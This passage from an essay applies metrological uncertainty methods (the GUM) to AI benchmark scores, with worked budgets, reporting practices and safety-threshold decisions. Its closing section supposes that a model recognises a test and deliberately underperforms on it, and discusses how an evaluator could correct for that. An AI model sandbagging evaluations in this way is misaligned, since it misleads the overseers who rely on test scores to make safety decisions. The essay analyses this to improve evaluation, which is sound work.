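- the coverage factor, the approximate level of confidence, and how the laboratory determined that level
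- every component of the uncertainty, how the laboratory evaluated it, and its degrees of freedom
- the correlations between inputs
- all corrections and constants, with their sources
- the measurement model

The note on uncertainty budgets in JCGM's vocabulary lists nearly the same items, plus the type of probability distribution. If the measurement model exists only as a computer program, the laboratory may cite the program. An AI evaluator can do this by publishing her evaluation code and naming the version she ran.

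JCGM also provides model sentences for stating a result. For the earlier five runs of GPQA-Diamond, the statement would read: "Average accuracy on the 198 questions, with the stated prompt, harness and grader, is (72.2 ± 2.0)%. The value 2.0 is an expanded uncertainty, obtained from a standard uncertainty of 0.71 points and a coverage factor of 2.78, for a 95% level of confidence with four degrees of freedom."

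"72.2 ± 2.0%" alone is ambiguous, because the 2.0 could be the half-width of a 95% interval or a standard uncertainty. If it were a standard uncertainty, the 95% interval would be at least twice as wide. JCGM therefore advises against writing a standard uncertainty after a ± sign and prefers parentheses, as in 72.2(0.7)%. It also recommends giving an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and rounding the value to match. A score of 143 out of 198 is 72.22%, but its uncertainty as a generalized accuracy is 3.2 points, so the score should be reported as 72.2%.

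When a laboratory measures several quantities at once, JCGM asks for the correlations between the results. A leaderboard also reports several measurements together, so one with 17 models would need 136 correlations, one for each pair. Publishing every model's result on every question is simpler, because readers can then calculate the correlation for any pair they want to compare.

Laboratories may also report the Type A and Type B totals separately. In the example where the error in an answer key was estimated by judgement, the choice of questions contributed 1.5 points of uncertainty and the judgement contributed 1.15, for a combined uncertainty of 1.9. A frequentist who rejects the judged component could still use the 1.5.

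JCGM objects to making a stated uncertainty larger just to be safe. A developer that wants to keep a model's score well below a danger threshold should therefore state the safety margin separately from the uncertainty, so that people who use the score for other purposes can leave the margin out.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a testing laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its results, or to estimate it from theory or experience if the test method rules out a rigorous calculation. The test report has to include the uncertainty only if it matters to the validity or use of the result, if the customer asks for it, or if it affects whether a product meets a limit. An AI score used to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would meet the last condition.

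### What developers and evaluators publish

AI developers report most of their scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to a vendor's blog, Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives coding scores at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling, averaged over five trials, unless otherwise noted. These settings are part of the measurand, and knowing them can matter more than having an uncertainty interval. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond, scores rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum effort, so a reader who didn't know the effort level could be wrong by about 19 points.

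Anthropic took the scores for competing models from the developers' own cards and did not rerun the tests. Any gap between models in such a table therefore includes the effects of different prompts, harnesses and effort levels.

An uncertainty interval does not reveal errors in the description of the measurand. Anthropic corrected two such errors in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and changed the effort level given for Fable 5's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark from maximum to high. It listed the corrections in a dated changelog, so anyone who has already used the figures can check them.

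Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so a cybersecurity score for one may not apply to the other. The announcement also describes the new versions as "up to 30% faster" than their predecessors, but a reader can't work out the typical gain from a maximum.

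*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint report by two government evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It charts success rates on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The caption identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals but doesn't specify whether they reflect repeated attempts, the choice of vulnerabilities, or both, so a reader can't tell whether they apply to other vulnerabilities.

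In its 2025 system cards, OpenAI explained that it calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and acknowledged that the intervals could be too narrow. They leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems, so they apply only to accuracy on the benchmark itself. With few attempts per problem, resampling also understates the variation between runs. For example, a model that solves a problem 90% of the time will succeed in all of four attempts about 66% of the time. Resampling four successes always gives four successes, so the problem appears to have no variation. On average across problems, resampling four attempts recovers only three-quarters of the true run variance. Multiplying the variance by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of attempts per problem (here 4/3), corrects this.

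The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard's intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR's intervals include. Leelawat and Griffin listed each component of uncertainty separately for Watson & Holmes, but few evaluators do this. The table pairs some of the GUM's requirements with examples from AI evaluation.

| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditions that define the measurand | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5: maximum effort, default sampling, average of five trials |
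| Level of confidence | NIST, Kimi K3: error bars are 95% confidence intervals |
| Source of the uncertainty | OpenAI, 2025: repeated attempts at the same problems |
| Components outside the interval | METR, Claude Opus 4.6: errors in human times may lower the horizon by 0 to 60% |
| Separate components and their total | Leelawat and Griffin, Watson & Holmes: 0.15 marks from questions, 0.08 from runs, 0.17 combined |

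### An audit of research papers

For research papers there are broader figures. Anand used five search queries, fixed in advance, to collect 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and drew a sample of 320. An AI model coded 312 of them successfully, and 227 of those compared AI systems using an AI grader. The percentages below therefore describe 227 papers, although Anand calls the study an audit of 628. (A caption in the paper gives the number as 92, but the percentages match whole numbers of papers only if the total is 227.)

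| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model graded the answers | 91.2% |
| Number of questions | 70.0% |
| Any uncertainty: an interval, a standard deviation or a significance test | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the grader | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 19.8% |
| Control for the order in which the grader saw the answers | 15.9% |

For each item, the coding model had to quote a supporting passage or answer that the paper did not state the item. To check the results, Anand had a second model from another developer code the sample again under different instructions, and a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the models' answers.

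Anand reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The person coded 5 of the 30 papers (16.7%) as having run the evaluation more than once, and the first model coded 6 (20.0%) that way. They disagreed on one paper, so the observed agreement was 29/30, or 96.7%. Two coders who answered yes at these rates would agree on 70% of papers by chance, which gives κ = (0.967 − 0.70)/0.30 = 0.89. Over all the items, kappa was 0.73.

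The two models agreed much less on this question, with a kappa of 0.47 and estimates of 15% and 29%. Anand trusts the lower estimate because the person agreed closely with the first model. That seems reasonable, but a sample of 30 papers is small, and the 95% interval for 5 out of 30 runs from about 7 to 34%. The first model's estimate of 19.8%, from 227 papers, is more precise, with an interval of about 15 to 25%. It is probably a little high because the coding also counted papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order of the answers.

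The estimated share of papers that report any uncertainty depends more on who coded them. Agreement between coders had a kappa of 0.65, and Anand gives a range of 46 to 67% for the share, so between a third and just over half of the papers gave no uncertainty for their results.

Papers that give an interval may still leave out the uncertainty from the grader. Anand calculated that an author who resamples only the questions would get a half-width of 0.34 to 0.49 points on the 5-point scale. With one grader and 30 questions, the smallest difference the author could reliably detect is 0.58 to 1.24 points. The interval is too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, depending on the benchmark.

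Readers also cannot estimate the uncertainty themselves unless a paper states at least the grader and the number of questions, which 64% of the papers do. Anand compared 60 published improvements with the detection threshold for MT-Bench. Of the improvements from papers that state both details, 40% exceeded the threshold, compared with 24% of the rest. Anand suggests that better-documented papers may also use more questions. But the 16-point difference has a standard uncertainty of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvements were on other benchmarks, for which the MT-Bench threshold is only a rough guide.

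### What official guidance asks for

NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2) is the closest thing the United States has to an official guide for reporting AI evaluations. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, NIST's list of AI announcements did not include a final version. The practices are voluntary.

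According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's advice on statistics names two sources of variation that add together: the random sampling of a model's replies and the hypothetical sampling of test items. The draft draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, a general guide to measurement uncertainty, so the GUM's approach has already reached AI evaluation indirectly. NIST also cautions in the draft that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, which can introduce random or systematic variation. Under the GUM, the evaluator would also have to specify the prompt and environment in the definition of the measurand or add uncertainty components for them.

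The other recommendations in NIST's draft would help readers make their own calculations. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items, describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. Keller and colleagues' report on mixed models goes further, according to NIST's summary, by arguing that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. An evaluator who does so has to say whether the questions are a sample from a larger set or the whole set of interest.

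The best-practice document from NAAIMES covers uncertainty in one sentence, in a list of common problems. That sentence calls for "appropriate uncertainty quantification" and gives standard errors, confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals as examples. An interval based only on reruns would satisfy this wording. The document also excludes interpretation of results and does not cover AI agents in depth, so it offers little guidance on differences between harnesses.

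NAAIMES is much more thorough about records. Evaluators should keep the full logs of the tested model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. They should also record which settings they tried and rejected. If they publish these records, readers can see how many configurations the best score was chosen from, which they need to know to correct for selection. NAAIMES also regards preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model, so they cannot choose the measurand after seeing the scores.

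The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting. They also want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task, and how performance changes with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated faults. In their view, nobody should present a single run as evidence of reliable capability.

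Part of their reason differs from the GUM's. Suppose one agent solves the same 70 of 100 tasks in every run, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task in any run. Both score 70% on average, and enough runs would make the uncertainty of either average very small. But only users of the first agent can learn which tasks to avoid. For users, variation between runs is therefore worth measuring in itself, as well as being a source of uncertainty in the average. A report can give both the standard deviation between runs and the standard uncertainty of the mean if it labels them clearly.

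Measures of reliability need their own uncertainty budgets because the same benchmark error can affect reliability and accuracy differently. On τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, some tasks had grading errors, so an agent that was confident and right could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the Princeton researchers used only verified tasks, almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved. They concluded that benchmark errors distort such measures more than they distort accuracy.

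### When a shorter report is enough

Not every score needs a complete budget. JCGM notes that many everyday measurements in industry and commerce are made without stating an uncertainty. If an instrument is regularly calibrated or inspected and meets its specifications, users can infer the uncertainty from those specifications. Reports need more detail higher up the calibration chain, in calibration laboratories and national institutes. A laboratory may also refer to a published document for the details, as long as it keeps the document consistent with the procedure it actually uses.

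Benchmark makers could similarly publish one detailed uncertainty budget for a standard set-up, and evaluators who used that set-up would cite it. A leaderboard would then need only a value, a standard uncertainty and a link to the budget for each model. But JCGM's exemption relies on calibration, and benchmarks have no accepted standard to calibrate against. Benchmark makers would also have to revise the budget whenever the benchmark changed, as Terminal-Bench did between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

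Cost justifies omitting some parts of the uncertainty budget better than others. NAAIMES advises evaluators to balance the number of items and trials against their resources, but does not specify which practices to prioritize when money is short. Evaluators can state the prompt, effort level and number of runs at no cost. They can also calculate the uncertainty from the choice of questions at no extra cost, because this requires only the results of a single run. Testing several harnesses or graders can be expensive, but an evaluator who can't afford it can make a Type B evaluation using a figure from similar studies, such as Messing's 3.5 points for the interaction between model and harness.

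A large difference between models can also make a detailed budget unnecessary. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 to 6% on FrontierCode Diamond at every effort level, about 25 points below the new Claude models' best result. If both developers' models ran under the same conditions, chance would be a plausible explanation only if the gap's standard uncertainty were at least about 13 points, which few budgets would reach.

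The condition matters because a change of harness alone can produce a gap just as large, as it did for GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench. Scores copied from competitors' system cards carry this risk even when the gap is large.

Headlines and leaderboards must be short to be readable, but one sentence is enough to state the main facts about a score's uncertainty. For the earlier example of 85% on 198 questions, an evaluator could write: "85 ± 5% (95% interval) on questions like these, covering the choice of questions and variation between runs, but not prompt wording." A company that plans to write its own prompts would then know that the interval is too narrow for its purposes, because it leaves out prompt wording.

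## A complete uncertainty budget for one score

To give that company a usable interval, the evaluator has to add the missing components to the budget. The following example is invented, but its components are similar in size to those on real benchmarks.

An AI agent researches 200 questions with a search tool and a code interpreter. It attempts each question five times, using one harness and one prompt, and four language models grade its answers against an answer key. After the evaluator corrects every fault she knows about, the average score is 72%. She wants to know the model's accuracy on questions of this kind, averaged over reasonable prompts and comparable harnesses, as competent graders with a correct key would judge it.

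Her measurement model adds a correction to the observed average for each source of doubt:

Y = observed average + δ(items) + δ(runs) + δ(prompt) + δ(harness) + δ(grader) + δ(key)

Her best estimate of each remaining correction is zero, so the score stays at 72%. All the sensitivity coefficients are 1, so she can enter each standard uncertainty in percentage points.

| Component | How she evaluated it | Type | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance | Degrees of freedom |
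|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Between-item variance of 0.16, ÷ 200 | A | 2.83 | 30% | 199 |
| Runs | Within-item variance of 0.04, ÷ 1,000 | A | 0.63 | 1% | 800 |
| Prompt | Limits of ±1.5 points, ÷ √3 | B | 0.87 | 3% | 8 |
| Harness | Borrowed from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | B | 3.5 | 46% | 2 |
| Grader | Standard deviation of 4.0 between four graders, ÷ √4 | A | 2.0 | 15% | 3 |
| Answer key | Limits of ±2 points, ÷ √3 | B | 1.15 | 5% | 8 |
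| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | | 5.2 | 100% | 8 |

The prompt limits are a little wider than the differences Messing found among four prompts on MMLU. The harness figure is Messing's estimate of the model-by-harness interaction. The four graders gave average scores of 67.5, 70, 74 and 76.5%. Errors in the answer key could have raised or lowered the score by up to 2 points.

With a coverage factor of 2, the expanded uncertainty is 10.3 points, so the interval runs from about 62 to 82%. An evaluator who included only the choice of items and the variation between runs would get a standard uncertainty of 2.9 points and an interval from 66 to 78%.

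Run noise hardly matters here. An unlimited number of runs would lower the combined uncertainty from 5.17 to 5.13 points, and a single run would raise it to only 5.32. Running the agent once in each of five harnesses would use the same 1,000 attempts but divide the harness variance by five, lowering the combined uncertainty to 4.1 points. Doubling the number of questions would take twice as many attempts and lower it only to 4.7.

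### Traps in combining the components

Two lines of a budget can cover the same effect. Harnesses come with their own instructions, so the 3.5 points for the harness probably include some of the effect of prompt wording. The overlap matters little in this budget, because removing the prompt line would lower the total only to 5.1 points.

Counting run noise twice can inflate a component. Suppose the evaluator had tried several prompts, with one run under each, and found a standard deviation of 1.7 points between their scores. Repeated runs with the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the 1.7 points already include run noise. Subtracting the variances leaves √(1.7² − 1.4²), or about 1 point, for the prompt itself.

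The root sum of squares also assumes that the errors are independent. If this harness makes the agent write long, confident answers and the four graders give that style higher scores, the harness and grader errors both push the score up. A correlation of 0.5 between them would raise the total to 5.8 points. If all six errors were perfectly correlated, the total would be the sum of the components, 11.0 points.

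Correlation matters more when the evaluator averages several benchmarks. Suppose she tests the model on ten benchmarks with budgets like this one, and the prompt, harness and grader errors are the same on all ten. The uncertainty of the average is then 4.2 points, because only the errors from items, runs and answer keys cancel. Dividing 5.2 by √10 would give 1.6 points, which would be right only if all the errors were independent.

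The borrowed harness component needs the most scrutiny, because it is the largest and comes from a different kind of test. Agents on Terminal-Bench install software and write code, and a harness may matter less when the task is to look up facts. Halving the component would lower the total to 4.2 points, and doubling it would raise the total to 8.0.

The evaluator should also check whether the borrowed figure comes from scores in a similar range, because a harness has less room to change a score close to 100%. An effect of 3.5 points on a score of 60% corresponds to 0.146 in log-odds, which would be 2.9 points at 72% and only 0.7 points at 95%. This conversion assumes that the harness effect is constant in log-odds. Nobody has established that, but it is more plausible than an effect that is constant in points.

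Finally, the two most uncertain components have few degrees of freedom. The harness component has two, because the evaluator trusts that figure only to within 50%, and the grader component has three, because it comes from four graders. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives 8 effective degrees of freedom for the total, which raises the 95% coverage factor from 2 to 2.31 and the expanded uncertainty from 10.3 to 11.9 points. If the evaluator had measured the harness effect well enough to trust it to within 25%, the total would have 28 effective degrees of freedom and an expanded uncertainty of 10.6 points.

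### The difference between two models

Suppose a second model scores 66% on the same questions, with the same prompt, harness, graders and answer key, and its uncertainty components are about the same size. The uncertainty of the 6-point gap depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. The correlations below are assumptions consistent with the earlier findings.

| Component | Each score | Correlation | Gap |
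|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 2.83 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Runs | 0.63 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt | 0.87 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Harness | 3.5 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Grader | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Answer key | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 5.2 | | 6.2 |

The gap between the two models' scores would have an uncertainty of 7.3 points if the scores were independent. Using the same test for both models lowers this only to 6.2, because the harness affects different models differently and this interaction doesn't cancel when the scores are subtracted.

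The gap is slightly smaller than its standard uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed and the evaluator had no earlier reason to prefer either model, there is about an 83% probability that the first model is better. If she limits the comparison to this harness, the uncertainty falls to 3.8 points and the probability rises to 94%.

### Deciding whether a model is below a threshold

Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model whose accuracy on questions of this kind exceeds 80%. The model scored 72%, and the developer wants to release it without the safeguards.

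JCGM covers such decisions in a separate part of the GUM, JCGM 106:2012, which deals with conformity assessment, or checking whether something meets a requirement. If the normal curve describes what the evaluator knows about the true value, the probability that it exceeds an upper limit T is

1 − Φ((T − y)/u)

where y is the measured value, u is its standard uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the full budget, the limit is 8/5.17 = 1.55 standard uncertainties above the score, and the probability is 6%. With the short budget of items and runs, it is 2.76 standard uncertainties above the score, and the probability is 0.3%. By leaving out four components, an evaluator would understate the risk by a factor of about 20.

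The policy also needs a decision rule. Under *simple acceptance*, any model that scores below 80% passes. This rule is easy to apply, but a model that scores just under 80% has almost a 50% chance of being above the limit. One way to control that risk is to use simple acceptance only when the expanded uncertainty is below an agreed maximum. Inspectors of measuring instruments, for example, have required the expanded uncertainty to be no more than a third of the largest error they allow.

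Another way is to add a *guard band*, a safety margin between the limit and the highest score that passes. A common choice is twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the probability of wrongly passing a model at or below 2.3%.

| Budget | Standard uncertainty | Probability of exceeding 80% | Highest score that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items and runs only | 2.9 | 0.3% | 74.2% |
| All components except the harness | 3.8 | 2% | 72.4% |
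| All six components | 5.2 | 6% | 69.7% |

A score of 72% passes with the short budget and fails with the full one. This kind of guard band rewards developers for leaving components out, so a policy that uses one should list the components every budget must contain. If the policy also specified the harness, the second row would apply, and the model would still fail, but by less than half a point.

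Guard bands can also work in the opposite direction, when an authority wants strong evidence before it penalises someone. In JCGM's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a 100 km/h limit, they should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. By similar reasoning, a regulator who wanted clear evidence that a model was over the limit before restricting it would require a score of about 90%, using the same guard band of twice the standard uncertainty.

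Scores between 70 and 90% are therefore inconclusive, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. JCGM leaves that choice to policymakers because it depends on the consequences of each mistake. If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should have to show that the model is below the limit.

A threshold decision concerns only one side of the interval, so evaluators can report a one-sided result. Leelawat and Griffin did this when they compared GPT-5 with human players of their detective game. Their best estimate was that GPT-5 ranked at the 98th percentile, and they were 95% confident that it ranked at the 86th or higher.

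The 6% depends on two further assumptions, one of which is that the distribution is normal. JCGM uses a t-distribution when the uncertainty comes from a small sample, as in its example of a laboratory that tests livestock for a banned steroid and has only ten calibration samples. Using a t-distribution with this budget's 8 degrees of freedom raises the 6% to 8%.

The other assumption is that the evaluator knew little about the model before the test. Suppose earlier versions had led her to expect 65%, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. Combining this with the test result by Bayes' theorem would lower the probability of exceeding 80% to less than 0.1%. If she had expected 78% instead, the probability would be about 9%. A developer would benefit from the lower expectation, so someone else should set the prior expectation, or the policy should ignore prior expectations.

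For many safety thresholds, the average over harnesses is also the wrong measurand, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the harness in which it performs best. If the scores from ten suitable harnesses have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the best score is on average 1.54 × 3.5 = 5.4 points above the mean. Using the best harness raises the estimate to about 77% and the probability of exceeding 80% to roughly 30%. Changing the measurand affects that probability more than any correction to the statistics.

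None of these calculations shows that 80% is the right limit. JCGM treats the limit as an exact number and keeps doubt about the consequences of exceeding it separate from measurement uncertainty. If nobody knows whether models become dangerous at 70% or 90%, a better uncertainty budget won't help much.

### Does the GUM apply to AI scores?

The objection that an AI score has no well-defined measurand is a reason to define the measurand better, which the GUM requires anyway. JCGM's broad view of measurement even includes conceptual and theoretical results. But the GUM's main text is concerned with physical quantities that have an essentially unique value, and JCGM 106 sets a similar condition for its decision rules. A threshold of "80% on this benchmark" doesn't meet that condition if the policy doesn't specify a harness, because the same model may score above 80% in one harness and below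 it in another.

A related objection is that scores have no real unit. A percentage is a ratio of two counts, so it needs no physical unit, but a percentage point on one benchmark may not represent the same amount of ability as a point on another. Electrical metrologists have faced a milder version of this problem. In an example from the GUM, a laboratory calibrates a voltage standard against a reference whose value metrologists have fixed by agreement. The relative uncertainty is 2 parts in 100 million if the laboratory states the result in terms of that agreed value, and 20 times larger if it converts the result to volts. Similarly, an AI score can be precise relative to a stated benchmark, but expressing it as a general ability would add an unknown amount of uncertainty.

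A third objection is that "right" and "wrong" are categories without a magnitude, like blood groups. Metrologists call these nominal properties. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology states that measurement does not apply to them, and the GUM covers quantities almost exclusively.

Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, propose an extension in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*. Their examples are programs that identify land cover in satellite images and detect an irregular heartbeat from a wearable sensor. Instead of one category, the program gives a probability for each, and this set of probabilities plays the role that a distribution plays for a quantity. An analyst can carry the probabilities into later calculations or summarise them in a single number. One such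 number is the normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log_K p_k

where p_k is the probability of category k and K is the number of categories. It is 0 when the program is certain and 1 when all the categories are equally likely.

Researchers do not agree on how to summarize uncertainty about a category. If a program assigns 90% probability to one of two categories, the entropy is 0.47, but Wilcox's variation ratio, which Bilson and colleagues also discuss, is 0.2. Neither number should be entered in a budget that is expressed in percentage points.

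The objection is weaker than it looks for benchmark scores. A score can have an ordinary standard uncertainty even though a single right-or-wrong answer can't, because the share of right answers is a quantity, like the share of faulty parts from a factory.

The extension is more useful for the grader, which is a classifier. Suppose it grades 160 of the 200 answers with certainty and gives each of the other 40 a 70% chance of being correct. If those probabilities are accurate, each doubtful answer should add 0.7 to the total instead of 1, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the 40 errors are independent, they contribute √(40 × 0.21) = 2.9 questions, or about 1.4 points, to the uncertainty of the score. If all 40 depend on the same ambiguous instruction and are either all correct or all wrong, they contribute 9.2 points. The probabilities for individual answers don't show which case applies.

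Metrologists disagree about whether assigning a category counts as measurement. According to Bilson and colleagues, NIST and New Zealand's national laboratory have used "measurement" for both categories and quantities, while the current vocabulary uses "examination" for categories. The working group's draft fourth edition of the vocabulary covers nominal properties more fully. But JCGM's minutes from January 2026 record that the group did not settle on its own definition of examination uncertainty, because the definition of measurement uncertainty was still in dispute. The draft instead refers readers to an existing vocabulary for clinical laboratories.

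The working group on the GUM is at an earlier stage. It held a workshop on AI in November 2025 to find out how it could contribute, and concluded, among other things, that metrological principles are valuable for assuring the quality of AI data and results. It did not produce a method for benchmark scores, and none of the GUM's twelve published or planned parts is specifically about AI.

### Models that recognise a test, and sources nobody listed

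An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use, whereas measuring a gauge block doesn't change its length. If the model performs worse on purpose, its score will be equally low across every run, prompt and grader.

Physical instruments can also disturb what they measure. A voltmeter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage between its terminals, and the GUM treats this as a systematic effect that the analyst should correct. An evaluator could make a similar correction if she knew roughly how large the effect of testing was. Suppose she compared obvious tests with tasks that closely resemble real use, and concluded that the model might be underperforming on the obvious tests by 0 to 6 points. The correction would be +3 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1.7. The estimate would rise to 75%, and the probability of exceeding 80% would rise from 6% to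 18%.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because electrical theory predicts the voltmeter's effect, and no comparable theory predicts how a model will react to a test. The model might also recognise the realistic tasks as tests, and the evaluator would then find no difference between the two. If she can't defend any limits for the effect, she should state in the budget that it is excluded, and a safety decision should not rest on the score alone.

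A budget contains only the sources of uncertainty that someone thought of. The evaluator can look for missing ones by comparing independent results. Suppose two teams test the same model on the same 200 questions, each with its own prompt, harness and graders. Errors from the questions and the answer key affect both teams equally, so only the other four components can make their scores differ. Those four give each score an uncertainty of 4.2 points, so the difference between the scores has an uncertainty of 5.9 points. A 5-point difference would be unsurprising, but a 15-point difference would suggest that something is missing from the budget.

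If the two teams had counted only run noise, they would expect their scores to agree within about 2 points, so even the 5-point difference would show that their budgets were incomplete.

More teams make the check more sensitive. If ten teams' scores had a standard deviation of 7 points instead of the expected 4.2, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Subtracting the variances would give a missing component of about 5.6 points, larger than any in the original budget. The teams would still have to find its cause, but they could widen their intervals in the meantime. JCGM has planned a separate part of the GUM on the statistics of such comparisons between laboratories.

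Agreement between teams is weaker evidence, because they may share an error. Ten teams that use the same faulty answer key will all be wrong by a similar amount, and a model that recognises the benchmark may underperform for all of them. Some of the teams should write new questions of the same kind, with their own answer keys. The comparison then includes errors from the questions and the key, but each pair of scores is harder to judge, because the difference between two fully independent scores has a standard uncertainty of 7.3 points. Two teams would need to disagree by about 15 points before either had good reason to doubt its budget.
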